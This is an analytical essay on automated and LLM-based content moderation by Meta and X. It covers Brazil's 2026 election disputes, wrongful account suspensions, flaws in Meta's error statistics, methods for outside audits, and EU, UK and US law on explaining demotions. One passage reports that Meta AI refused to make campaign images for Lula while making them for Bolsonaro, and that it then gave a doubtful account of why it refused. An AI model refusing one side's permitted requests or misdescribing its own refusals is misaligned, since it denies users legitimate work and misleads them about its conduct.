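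Fraudsters imitate such programmes, and a president seeking re-election has good reason to advertise them, so scam ads and real ones can look alike. As with a quoted threat, the right label depends on who is speaking and why. The Oversight Board (2026) called the decision overenforcement of Meta's fraud policies and thought the case should have gone to an internal team of experts.

Lula's campaign complained to the court on 10 October that Meta was holding back its posts and favouring Bolsonaro's. The evidence was mixed. EconoTimes' *Meta Faces Brazil Election Bias Claims as Lula Instagram Accounts Face Restrictions* (2026) describes posts without a share button, Stories that people couldn't react to, and videos that played silently or too fast. A platform might disable sharing because of a risk label, but it probably wouldn't speed up a video for that reason, so at least some of these problems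 look like software faults.

The campaign also said that Bolsonaro's videos got 2.6 times as many views as Lula's, although Bolsonaro had fewer followers. *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil's Runoff Presidential Election* (Dias, 2026) reported that Meta acknowledged a fault in how it counted video views around the world. If Meta only miscounted the views, the fault didn't reduce the reach of Lula's videos. But a fault that undercounted everyone's views by the same proportion would not change the ratio, so it can explain the gap only if it affected Lula more. Bolsonaro's videos may also have been more popular, since he had just won the first round.

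Part of the complaint concerned translation. Meta's software translated the comment "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!") as "Flávio future president!!", according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). An LLM may have translated it, but the error changed how readers understood the comment, not how many people saw it. It would become a moderation problem only if a classifier used the translation.

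Another part concerned Meta AI, the company's chatbot, which made campaign images for Bolsonaro but refused to make them for Lula. People outside Brazil didn't get these refusals, so Dias suspects a block specific to Brazil. When a columnist asked why it refused, the chatbot cited an automatic safety system, but this is weak evidence because models often misdescribe their own refusals. In any case, a filter on the images a chatbot will make doesn't reduce the reach of a post.

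On 16 October the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo reported on internal messages in which Meta employees acknowledged that Lula's accounts were restricted compared with Bolsonaro's. Meta replied that the faults were already public and that its employees had only been discussing the severity of those faults. The messages strengthen the claim that the candidates were treated unequally, but they don't show that anyone intended it or that a classifier was responsible.

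### What the Brazilian court could find out

In the court's first order, Judge Marco Aurélio Bellizze gave Meta 48 hours to explain whether it had limited the distribution of Lula's posts, excluded them from recommendations or blocked them in particular places. According to *TSE manda Meta esclarecer restrições a postagens da campanha de Lula* (Richter, 2026), Bellizze remarked that the events had happened in an environment that only Meta controls.

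On 15 October Bellizze ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Without a valid justification, Meta could not reduce the distribution of campaign content, leave it out of recommendations, restrict it in search or alter its metrics. Meta could still enforce its existing policies if it applied them equally to both campaigns. This rule would be hard to apply to a classifier that flagged one side's harmless ads more often, because the written policy would be the same for both candidates.

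Four days later, the court found Meta's answer insufficient and gave it 24 hours to prove that it hadn't restricted either candidate. Meta responded with 17 measures, including a promise that a person would review, within two hours, any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' ad accounts. Bolsonaro's campaign then joined the case, saying that Meta had treated it unfairly as well.

Electoral prosecutors told the court that Meta still hadn't fully complied, particularly with the requirement to explain how its AI tool treated content about each candidate. They also argued that the errors varied by candidate, which they said undermined Meta's explanation that technical faults were to blame. This variation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a technical fault can affect candidates unevenly, for example if it affects only accounts with a particular setting. For the same reason,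 Meta's explanation, even if true, wouldn't show that the candidates had equal reach.

Lula won the runoff with 51.8% of the valid votes. When Wallace's article appeared on 3 November, the court hadn't decided whether to fine Meta, and federal prosecutors had filed a separate civil suit.

Mistaken labels may have affected ordinary users more than Lula. CTRL+Z, a nonprofit that Dias cofounded and directs, collected more than 1,100 reports of blocked accounts, restricted features and sudden drops in reach. In some of these reports, Meta had apparently classified activists' posts as child sexual abuse material or terrorism. These would be very damaging risk labels, but the reports can't show whether an LLM assigned them.

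More than 90% of the reports came from Lula's supporters, but this doesn't necessarily mean that Meta restricted them at a higher rate. Suppose Meta wrongly restricts one in 1,000 accounts on each side, and the survey reaches a million supporters of Lula and 100,000 of Bolsonaro. If everyone affected responds, CTRL+Z receives 1,000 reports from Lula's supporters and 100 from Bolsonaro's. About 91% of the reports would then come from Lula's supporters, even though Meta restricted both sides at the same rate. To detect a bias, researchers would need to know how many accounts Meta restricted on each side and how many active accounts each side had.

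### The No Kings suspension

No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against Donald Trump, held thousands of events on 17 October to encourage early voting. Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time. The account stayed offline for about 90 minutes, and the organisers couldn't post again until after 5 p.m., according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026).

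Meta has given two explanations. That evening its spokesperson, Andy Stone, apologised for an error and said that posting, sharing or commenting very frequently can trigger automated systems. The organisers replied that they had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day, Stone wrote that Meta's network-security systems had detected that a tool using Claude, Anthropic's LLM, was reading profiles, posts and hashtags. He said the rate of reading had risen about fourfold, in intense bursts.

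Stone's two explanations describe different behaviours, first writing and then reading, and neither involves what a post means. A security system can count how often an account loads pages without a language model, so on either explanation no LLM risk label was involved. The only LLM Meta mentioned was in the tool that did the reading.

No independent evidence shows which explanation is correct. Legum asked Meta whether the Trump administration or its allies had contacted it about No Kings, and Meta didn't answer that question. The coalition also received reports that other people's posts about the protests and early voting were inaccessible or seemed suppressed. A security check on one account wouldn't explain those problems, but the reports remain unconfirmed.

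The Oversight Board asked why Meta's safeguards hadn't caught the mistake and why No Kings wasn't part of cross-check, a programme in which people review decisions about certain important accounts before Meta acts. Cross-check would probably have helped, as would the two-hour review that Meta promised in Brazil, but both are for prominent accounts. A small-town newspaper that lost its page over the clerk story could expect neither, and a Meta vice president probably wouldn't explain the decision on X.

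### The Florida Senate candidate's page

On the evening of 27 October, a week before the election, Meta suspended "Latinos Con Angie", an Instagram page run by the campaign of Angie Nixon, the Democratic Senate candidate in Florida. The campaign was posting from a rally in Osceola County, which has a large Puerto Rican community. Nixon said the page was back an hour later (Ferguson, 2026, *Why Did Meta Take Down This Democratic Candidate's Instagram Page?*).

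Instagram told the campaign that the account, or activity on it, had broken the rules on account integrity. The notice allowed 180 days to appeal, until 25 April 2027 (Carbonaro, 2026, *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*). That is generous for most users but of little help to a candidate with seven days left in the campaign.

The notice didn't identify a post. McMorris (2026), in *Meta Suspends Angie Nixon's Latino Outreach Instagram Page*, reported on 29 October that Meta hadn't publicly explained the suspension. By 3 November Meta had blamed its automated systems, according to Wallace. "Automated systems" could mean an LLM, an older classifier or a security check like the one in the No Kings case. The page was for Latino voters, but there is no evidence that a model misread a post in Spanish.

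Legum describes the No Kings suspension as one of a series of errors that affected Trump's critics, including Albanian groups protesting a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law. The series is a good reason to investigate, but it covers only critics, so it can't show how often Meta makes the same errors with Trump's supporters.

### What "13% fewer mistakes" leaves out

In November 2026, Meta employees told The Guardian that the company's AI systems have trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts that should stay up. They also said that users now find it harder to get mistakes fixed. "It's been really a mess," one of them said (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

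The employees described "skeleton teams", though summaries of the report differ on how small these are. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams have two-thirds or half of their former staff. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), from the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24, reports that layoffs cut some teams by half or two-thirds.

Meta replied that, in its latest tests, the new systems made on average 13% fewer mistakes than people "when enforcing against violating content" and found 10% more actual violations. If these figures hold up in daily use, the improvement is substantial, because the systems reduced both kinds of error.

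The employees could still be right. Suppose people and an LLM each review the same 100,000 posts, 5,000 of them in smaller languages.

| Posts | Number | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 95,000 | 9,500 (10%) | 7,700 (8.1%) |
| Smaller languages | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| All | 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,700 |

The LLM makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in the smaller languages. A manager who looked only at the total would see an improvement and miss the decline that an employee handling complaints in one of those languages would notice. The total could also hide differences between subjects, for example if the LLM were much better than people at spotting scams but worse at recognising news reports.

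The 13% could also mean more than one thing. Suppose people remove 1,000 posts, of which 900 break the rules and 100 don't. The LLM finds 10% more violations, so it correctly removes 990 posts. If it makes 13% fewer wrongful removals, it wrongly removes 87. But if the 13% refers to the share of removals that are wrong, that share falls from 10% to 8.7%, and the LLM wrongly removes about 94. Wrongful removals fall in both cases, but only about half as much in the second.

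A more accurate classifier can still make more mistakes in total if it reviews more posts. If an LLM makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but reviews twice as many posts as people did, the number of mistakes rises by 74%. Meta hasn't published how the number of decisions has changed, so outsiders can't tell whether this is happening.

In March, Meta promised to compare its systems with its most experienced reviewers, but the published figures refer only to "humans". This matters because an LLM can outperform a contractor who can't read a post's dialect much more easily than a fluent reviewer. The figures may also miss value-laden errors, as Meta's precision metric can.

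### Are the new systems responsible?

Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 takedowns of Meta accounts in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. The monthly average rose about sixfold, from 17.5 to 109.5. Some of the increase may come from more people learning about the group and reporting takedowns to it. Some of the takedowns may also have been justified.

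Even wrongful account bans aren't necessarily made by LLMs. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes several cases from a New York Times investigation. Camille Hanson and her husband lost the accounts of their English-teaching business, which had nearly a million followers, after Meta accused them of fraud. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost hers over alleged child exploitation material, and it turned out that hackers had taken over the accounts.

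Meta said its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases are evidence against the systems that LLMs are replacing, and the hacking case may not involve a misread post. Meta could show which type of system was responsible across more accounts by publishing successful complaints separately for each type.

Meta could test the employees' claim about languages without a huge study. It could draw a random sample of posts from the review queue in each language and record what the LLM and the usual reviewers decided about each post. Fluent speakers who hadn't seen either decision would then judge the posts, with journalists helping on the news stories. Meta would publish the false positive and false negative rates separately, with the number of posts used to calculate each.

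Suppose people wrongly flag 3% of acceptable posts in Tigrinya and the LLM wrongly flags 6%. If each judged about 750 acceptable posts, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both judged the same posts, the study would need about 75,000 for 100 languages, far fewer than the 540,000 tweets that Tonneau and colleagues had people label. Finding fluent judges in all 100 languages would be harder than collecting the posts.

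After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board asked Meta for a measurable way to evaluate its work on elections. Four years later, according to the Board, Meta still reports activity, such as the number of accounts it has removed, but publishes no metrics of how well its enforcement works.

### Arabic and Hebrew, before LLMs

Meta's older classifiers are a well-documented case of unequal errors. In May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were removing or hiding their posts. Meta commissioned the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to investigate, and BSR published its review in September 2022.

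BSR found that Meta had removed too much Arabic content and too little Hebrew content. At the time, Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none for Hebrew. The Arabic classifier probably worked less well on the Palestinian dialect, and Meta sometimes sent posts in that dialect to reviewers who spoke a different one. Someone at a contractor also mistakenly added the hashtag #AlAqsa, the name of a mosque in Jerusalem, to a list of blocked terms because an armed group has a similar name.

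BSR's review found no intentional bias, but found that Meta's practices had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression. Unlike most outside researchers, BSR had access to internal data, so it could trace unequal treatment to missing classifiers and misdirected posts. The review took 16 months, by which time nobody could restore the lost reach.

A leaked figure suggests how bad a classifier for one language can be. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists thousands of internal documents. According to one of them, systems for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. This most likely means that 77 of every 100 deletions were wrong, a precision of 23%, since Facebook can't have deleted 77% of all non-violent posts in Arabic.

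The figure covers one kind of rule in one language, so it isn't an error rate for all of Meta's Arabic moderation. It is also several years old, and the systems have changed. But a company-wide average could easily have hidden it, because terrorism removals in Arabic are a small part of everything Facebook removes.

Many speakers of less common languages had the opposite problem, too little moderation. APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, an essay by an internet rights group, reports that Facebook had only two people to review Sinhala posts when anti-Muslim violence broke out in Sri Lanka in 2018. In 2024, researchers submitted 22 ads with anti-Muslim abuse in five languages used in India, and Meta approved 14. LLMs could help considerably, but if Meta moves from having no classifier in a language to having an inaccurate one, its speakers could face the problem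 that Palestinians had.

### Looking for lost reach from outside

Demotion is harder to detect than removal because the post stays up. *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* (Rogers, 2025) introduces a set of University of Amsterdam studies that look for both practices from outside the platforms. None of the studies' methods can, on its own, distinguish the effect of a risk label from that of a ranking change or of readers losing interest.

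The Facebook study, by Rogers and Kamila Koronska, adapts a method that Craig Silverman of BuzzFeed News used in 2016. Silverman searched for election stories, ranked them by engagement on Facebook (likes, comments and shares), and compared the top 20 from mainstream outlets with the top 20 "fake news" stories. The fake stories got more engagement just before the election. Rogers and Koronska compared how well borderline content, which comes close to breaking a platform's rules, did in the elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024.

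Engagement combines how many people saw a post with how they reacted to it. If a story gets 600 likes, perhaps 10,000 people saw it and 6% liked it, or 6,000 saw it and 10% liked it. Demotion could explain the lower number of views, but outsiders usually see only the 600 likes. Rogers points out that such data can't separate users' interest from the platform's influence. Public view counts would help, but they can also be wrong, as the fault Meta admitted in Brazil shows.

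A newspaper can narrow down the causes of a drop in views by comparing its view counts with those of similar newspapers. Suppose its average post falls from 10,000 views to 6,000 in the month after it ran the clerk story. If similar newspapers lost 30% of their views that month, the paper would have expected 7,000, so only the other 1,000 lost views need a separate explanation. The paper can then check whether stories that quote threats lost more views than its other stories. If they did, a label is a more likely cause, but readers may also have tired of crime news, and a ranking model that predicts their reactions would demote those stories without any label.

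The same uncertainty applies to Gauthier and colleagues' finding that X's algorithm demotes traditional media.

In the Amsterdam study of X, Emillie de Keulenaar traced changes in the company's policies and used trace research to see which posts it moderated. In this method, researchers save posts soon after they appear, then return at intervals to record which have gone and what notices have replaced them. The wording of a notice can suggest who took the content down. "This video has been removed" may mean that the user did, while "this video has been disabled" may point to the platform. Daniel Jurg, Salvatore Romano and Bernhard Rieder used similar methods and data from YouTube's own interface to study which election videos the platform raised, demoted or removed.

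Trace research works best for removals after publication. It misses posts that a classifier blocks before anyone can save them, and a demoted post carries no notice. Researchers can record a post's position in search results or recommendations over time, but a fall from third place to thirtieth has many possible causes. Rogers says uneven enforcement at X and poor access to data at Facebook still need attention.

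### Test accounts and planted ads

Researchers can also create accounts with invented interests, which Rogers calls research personas, and record what a platform recommends to them. In one study, researchers used a persona interested in Viking culture to watch a series of YouTube videos and see whether the recommendations would lead to extremist material. The recommendations didn't, and the researchers found such material only by searching for it. Unlike a collection of complaints, test accounts can therefore disprove a popular suspicion.

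To investigate the clerk story, researchers might set up ten accounts that follow the newspaper and ten that don't. If the story appeared for all the followers and none of the others, it might have a label that blocks recommendations, or it might have scored too low to appear in the other accounts' feeds. Repeating the test with a similar story that paraphrases the threat would help distinguish these explanations, since a classifier that reacts to the quotation should treat the two stories differently.

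Test accounts also behave unlike real people, and software that makes them read hundreds of posts may look suspicious. If Meta's second explanation of the No Kings suspension is correct, its security systems react to this kind of automated reading. A platform could suspend an auditor's accounts without intending to block the audit.

Outsiders have more control when they plant ads, because they know what they submitted. For *Brazil* (2026), Amnesty International sent Facebook 15 ads in Brazilian Portuguese before the election and made sure none went live. Facebook failed to catch more than half of the election disinformation. Meta thus appears to have missed false election ads in the same campaign in which it blocked a genuine ad from Lula.

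The sample is small, so if eight of 15 such ads got through, the true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. The test also doesn't measure wrongful rejections, but researchers could easily extend it by submitting accurate ads about polling places or a newspaper's election coverage alongside the false ones, and counting how many Facebook refused. This would still test only the review of ads, which may use different models and thresholds from the review of ordinary posts.

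### Leaks and the EU database

Leaked documents can reveal what no outside test could, such as a 77% error rate or employees' private view of a fault. But whoever leaks them chooses what the public sees, and a message written during an emergency may contain a first guess that later proved wrong. Folha's messages would be much more informative alongside the engineers' final account of what caused the restrictions.

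The European Union's DSA Transparency Database is a more systematic source. Platforms must give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and they send these statements to the database. Each entry records the type of restriction, such as a demotion or removal, the grounds for it and whether the platform used automation. Researchers could use the database to see whether automated demotions for violent speech jumped in the week a platform changed its model.

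A jump could also come from a wave of real threats or a change in how the platform fills in the form. Rogers describes the entries as little more than counts by category, and the Amsterdam researchers found that Amazon seemed to have miscategorized some removals. The most serious gap is that entries don't refer to the posts themselves, so nobody can sample the posts to check whether the labels were right, or find out which entry concerns the clerk story. "Automated" also covers everything from a list of banned words to the latest LLM.

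The Digital Services Act also gives researchers a way to access platforms' internal data, but the Amsterdam researchers could not use it for their 2025 studies. They relied instead on scraping (copying data from web pages with software), marketing tools and test accounts.

A platform's own log would show directly how classifiers affected a single post if it recorded every label, the model that assigned it, the score and the ranking system's response. On 10 October, Bellizze asked Meta for part of this information about Lula's posts. Nine days later, the court still considered Meta's answer insufficient, even though the company faced a daily fine.

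## Law: who must give reasons and who answers for the decision

Brazil's electoral court questioned Meta because a president's campaign had complained. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform to give an explanation to anyone whose post it restricts, even if no court orders it to. The DSA has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to most others since February 2024.

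The Act protects users who are established or located in the EU, so the small-town American newspaper has no rights under it. Suppose instead that the paper is Irish, that the caller threatened a local election official, and that a platform demoted the story because its classifier labelled the quotation a violent threat.

### When a platform must give reasons

The final text of the Act (Council of the EU, 2022) defines content moderation as activities, "whether automated or not", aimed at illegal content or content that breaks a platform's terms. Its examples include demotion and removal.

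Under Article 17, a platform that restricts a post on either ground must send the author a statement of reasons by the time the restriction begins. The statement has to cover:

- what the platform did to the post and, where relevant, for how long and in which countries
- the facts it relied on, including whether it acted on a complaint
- whether it used automation to find the post or to make the decision
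- which law or rule the post breaks, and why
- how the author can challenge the decision.

The Irish reporter might learn that the platform had demoted the story for 14 days because software found a threat of arson, and could reply that the story was quoting the threat. The platform wouldn't have to name the LLM, publish its prompt or reveal the score.

The duty to give reasons applies only if the platform restricted the post because it considered the post illegal or against its terms. If a ranking model like X's Phoenix ranks a story low because it predicts that readers will dismiss it, the platform has not found that the story broke a rule, so the duty does not apply. Many other cases fall between a penalty and ordinary ranking.

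| Why the story lost reach | Does the platform owe a statement of reasons? |
|---|---|
| A classifier labels the quotation a violent threat, and the platform demotes the post | Yes |
| The platform hides the post while it waits in the review queue | Probably, if it hid the post because of a suspected violation |
| The post may stay up, but a label makes it ineligible for recommendation to strangers | Probably, if the eligibility rules are part of the terms |
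| An LLM gives the post a low quality score, which the ranking formula uses | Unclear |
| A ranking model predicts that few readers will like the post | No |

The Act defines terms and conditions as all clauses governing the relationship with users, "irrespective of their name or form", so a platform can't avoid the duty by calling its eligibility rules "guidelines".

Quality scores are harder to classify. Article 17 covers restrictions on "specific items of information", so a platform could argue that it changed a formula for everyone and didn't single out any post. But using an LLM to score each post individually looks more like moderation than changing a formula does. The zero scores that Bax found in X's code for replies raise the same problem. The author should normally get a statement of reasons if a zero means "spam", which X's terms forbid, but X has a decent argument that it owes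 none if a zero means "dull". This gives companies that don't want to explain their demotions a reason to describe them as ranking.

The Act also exempts platforms from giving reasons when they act against deceptive, high-volume commercial content, such as spam. The exemption doesn't cover political propaganda or harassment.

### Complaints and outside review

Article 20 gives the reporter at least six months to complain to the platform, electronically and free of charge. The six months start when the platform informs the reporter of the decision, so a platform can't use up that time by keeping a demotion secret. If the complaint shows that the story breaks no rule, the platform must reverse the demotion "without undue delay", but the Act sets no deadline in hours.

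In Europe, an LLM may make the first decision alone, but a platform can't decide a complaint about it "solely on the basis of automated means". Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints. Meta can therefore let LLMs take over its European review queue, but an appeal system run entirely by LLMs would break the law.

The Act doesn't specify how much the supervisor has to do. A supervisor who approves 600 LLM recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each. That may be long enough to spot a quotation in a short English post, but probably not to work out a dispute in the comments beneath it. The supervisor may also tend to agree with whatever the model recommends.

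Under Article 21, the reporter can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, and doesn't have to complain to the platform first. The service is free or nearly free for users, and the platform pays the body's fees if the user wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case. Both sides must take part in good faith, but the decision doesn't bind the platform. A favourable ruling after three months could help a newspaper that keeps losing stories to the same mistake, but it would come too late for a story about tomorrow's recount.

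Very small companies are exempt from these duties on complaints and outside dispute settlement, unless their platforms are among the largest. A newspaper that relies on a small local network may therefore have fewer rights there than on Facebook.

### What the public can learn about ranking

Article 27 requires platforms to state the main criteria their recommender systems use and explain why some count more than others. The reporter might learn from this that predicted complaints push a post down, but not why this story ranked low. X's published code gives far more detail than Article 27 seems to require, but it doesn't show why the story ranked low either.

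If a platform offers several ways of ranking posts, users must be able to switch between them easily. The largest platforms must also offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using data about people to predict what they want. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because this option was hard to find and users couldn't save it permanently. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta, which changed its interface for Dutch users in January 2026 while its appeal was under way (DSA Observatory's *Ineffective by design*, 2026). Meta maintained that the European Commission, not national courts, should handle such matters (Agence Europe's *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed*).

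A feed without profiling would not necessarily make the Irish story more visible. The platform cannot use a reader's past behaviour in that feed, but it can still apply the same risk label because the label depends on the post.

The Act also requires platforms to report on their automated moderation at least once a year, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". The largest platforms must break these down by the official languages of the EU's member states. This is the closest the law comes to requiring the language-by-language test that Meta hasn't published. But the requirement doesn't cover Arabic or Tigrinya, which many people in Europe post in. A platform can also report one accuracy figure for each language without showing how often it wrongly flags news.

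### Mekić against Twitter

In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist, posted a news item on X about criticism of an EU plan to scan private messages for images of child abuse. An automated system at X associated the post with child sexual exploitation, and X restricted his whole account. His account disappeared from search suggestions, his posts disappeared from search results, and people who didn't follow him no longer saw his posts in their timelines.

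X didn't tell Mekić about the restriction. He found out from other users, wrote to X and got a standard reply that a specialist would look at his request. X's lawyers explained the restriction in January 2024, after Mekić had gone to court and X had concluded that the post broke no rule. In an earlier email, which Mekić said he never received, X had mentioned safeguards to keep its system from restricting journalists and researchers.

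Mekić represented himself in a procedure for small cross-border claims. X (called Twitter in the case) argued that his account had kept its main functions and that the company's terms allowed it to withdraw any feature at any time. The Amsterdam District Court (2024) held that this clause was unfair to consumers and that X had broken its contract with him. The court awarded him $1.87, the price of about six days of his subscription.

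The court also found that X had breached Article 17. X had argued that the article covers restrictions on specific posts, not on accounts, but the judge held that hiding an account also hides its posts. None of X's messages contained everything the law requires, and the first didn't mention a restriction at all. The number of posts X handles was no excuse, since the Act imposes extra duties on large platforms because of their size.

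Despite this finding, the judge refused to formally declare that X had acted unlawfully or to order it to send a statement of reasons, because Mekić now knew the reason for the restriction and hadn't claimed any harm from the missing explanation. A platform can therefore ignore a user until the user sues, then avoid an order to explain by giving its reasons during the case. The judge did order X to give Mekić a proper point of contact, with a penalty of €100 for each day it failed to do so, and to pay €162.43 in costs.

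In *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (2024), Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, points out another limit, which is that demotion is hard to prove. Anyone can search for a missing account, but users have no such simple test for demotion in a feed. The Irish reporter would probably have to rely on the platform's own records.

### Getting the labels through data protection law

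Mekić also sued for those records under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that lets people see the data a company holds about them. On 4 July 2024, a day before the other ruling, the court ordered X to explain the automated decision behind the restriction, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports a penalty of €4,000 a day for not complying, which is forty times the daily penalty in the small claims case.

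X handed over notes from Guano, its internal moderation system, with large parts blacked out to protect trade secrets, and appealed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the originals, reviewed the redactions section by section, and rejected most of them in April 2026 (ICTRecht, *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog*, 2026). X couldn't explain how showing Mekić the unsuitable-content labels on his account would help anyone evade its systems. The court also found little danger in showing him a limited number of spam labels, some outdated. It let X withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, because spammers could use the times to work out how fast its defences respond, but X had to give the day of each action.

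This may be the most useful ruling so far for someone who suspects a hidden demotion, because it gives access to the labels. But the GDPR protects people, not companies, so a reporter could ask about a personal account, but a newspaper might not be able to ask about its page. The ruling also came two and a half years after the restriction.

The Dutch government expects the ruling to have a limited effect. Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, told parliament that the court had applied existing law to one set of facts, though the ruling made clear that companies can refuse access only in exceptional circumstances (van Bruggen (2026), in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*). Mekić had also asked the Dutch regulator, the ACM, to act against X, but it declined in March 2025. Van Bruggen said the ACM may take a pending civil case into account when it sets priorities.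 Suing may therefore make the regulator less likely to step in.

Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, won €27,279.03 from Meta over hidden restrictions that predated the DSA. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Belgian court held that he couldn't invoke freedom of expression directly against a private company. He won under the GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. If other courts follow, a platform that lets an LLM demote a politician or journalist without human involvement could have to pay damages.

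### Do explanations help the wrong people?

Techdirt's *DSA Ruling* (2024) objects that Article 17 forces sites to explain their decisions to trolls and seems to outlaw shadow banning, which works only if the target doesn't know about it. A harasser who learns of a ban can just open a new account. Leerssen accepts that explanations may help spammers and could be costly at the scale on which platforms operate, but considers these worries mostly theoretical while platforms explain so little.

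The objection applies most strongly to people determined to continue their abuse, and much less to a newspaper, which won't create 50 accounts to get around a label. A platform can tell an author which sentence broke which rule without publishing its threshold or the whole prompt. The Court of Appeal's treatment of the Guano notes shows that a judge can separate these two kinds of information, though no court could do this for millions of posts.

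### Enforcement so far

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. It opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, and Leerssen notes that these covered the company's duty to explain its demotion of political content.

In October 2025 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta didn't let users challenge moderation decisions effectively (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations*, 2025). Users of Facebook and Instagram couldn't add an explanation or evidence to an appeal, according to European Interest's *Commission*. The Irish reporter would then have no way to say "this is a quotation". Commission officials said they had received hundreds of complaints about Meta's platforms (heise online's *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint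 Reporting Systems*).

On 30 November 2026 the Commission made promises by Meta legally binding. *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that Meta has four months to simplify how users report illegal content and dispute its decisions. Users will be able to reach the reporting tool within two clicks, instead of 11 to 20. These changes could help many people, but easier appeals don't help those who never learn that a platform has demoted them.

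The Commission has been tougher on matters other than unexplained demotions. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. X is challenging the fine in court with the support of ADF International, a campaign group that calls the DSA a censorship law. On 3 December 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) accused Meta of failing to protect users from scam advertisements. So far, individuals such as Mekić have done more than the Commission to establish what Article 17 means in practice.

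### Advance notice for the media

The DSA lets a platform demote content and explain why at the same time. Under Article 18 of the European Media Freedom Act, whose rules for platforms have applied since August 2025, the largest platforms must give a recognised media outlet their reasons and 24 hours to reply before they remove its content or reduce the content's visibility for breaking their terms. They may allow less time in a crisis.

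With the six-hour half-life assumed earlier, the Irish story will have reached almost all its readers before the platform can demote it, even if the newspaper's objection fails. The platform must also prioritise complaints from recognised media and discuss the problem with any outlet it repeatedly restricts without good grounds.

The rule has large exceptions for illegal content and for steps a platform takes to protect children or to meet its DSA duty to reduce "systemic risks", which include risks to elections. If a platform demoted a story quoting a threat against an election official, it could argue that it did so to reduce a risk to the election. If that argument succeeded, the newspaper would lose the rule's protection when it most needed it.

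To qualify, an outlet declares that it is editorially independent of governments and parties, discloses its owners, answers to a regulator or a recognised press code, and doesn't publish AI-generated content without human review. The platform then accepts or rejects the declaration. If the platform has reasonable doubts about the outlet's oversight, it is supposed to ask the regulator or press body.

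Someone therefore has to decide who counts as media, and critics of the rule object to every option. If platforms decide, they gain the power to accredit the press. If governments decide, an unfriendly one could withhold recognition from its critics. If outlets declare themselves media, a propaganda site that lists its owners can claim a day's protection for each false story. The strictest test would protect established newspapers but exclude a resident who runs a neighbourhood page, even if that resident was the only person to report the threat.

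Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, uses three definitions, each with its own duty. The duties apply only to the biggest services, which the regulator Ofcom places in "Category 1".

| Protected content | What the platform must do | Would it cover the newspaper or the resident? |
|---|---|---|
| Content from recognised news publishers | Usually give notice and reasons, and consider a reply, before acting | The newspaper, if it meets the test |
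| Journalistic content | Take free expression into account and offer a fast complaints procedure | Both, if they posted for the purposes of journalism |
| Content of democratic importance | Take free expression into account and treat a wide range of political opinions alike | Both, if the post is meant to contribute to political debate in the UK |

A recognised news publisher needs, among other things, a standards code, a complaints procedure and material by more than one person, so a one-person local news site would not qualify. The wider category gives that site a fast complaints process instead of advance notice. This is a sensible compromise, although the Act is less clear about visibility than EU law. The Act's list of actions against publishers includes removing content, restricting access and "other action", such as warning labels, but does not name demotion.

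A platform that receives millions of posts a day will probably use software to identify journalism. An LLM that classifies only posts from established outlets as news could mislabel the resident's post twice, first as a threat and then as not journalism. The platform could reduce this risk by letting authors mark their posts as journalism and having a person review disputed cases.

### Moody v. NetChoice

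American law starts from the platform's rights. In 2021 Texas and Florida passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing opinions the platforms disliked. Texas banned platforms from discriminating by viewpoint, including in how visible they make a post. Florida barred them from removing or shadow banning a "journalistic enterprise" because of what it published. One way to qualify was to have 50,000 paying subscribers or 100,000 monthly users, more than most small-town papers have. Both states also required platforms to explain certain decisions to users.

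NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged both laws. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, decided on 1 July 2024, the Supreme Court sent the cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered, such as private messages and online marketplaces. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, nevertheless explained how the First Amendment applies to a feed like Facebook's. A platform that removes, labels or demotes posts under its own standards is making an expressive choice, much as a newspaper does when it selects articles. A state can't override those choices just to get a better balance of opinions.

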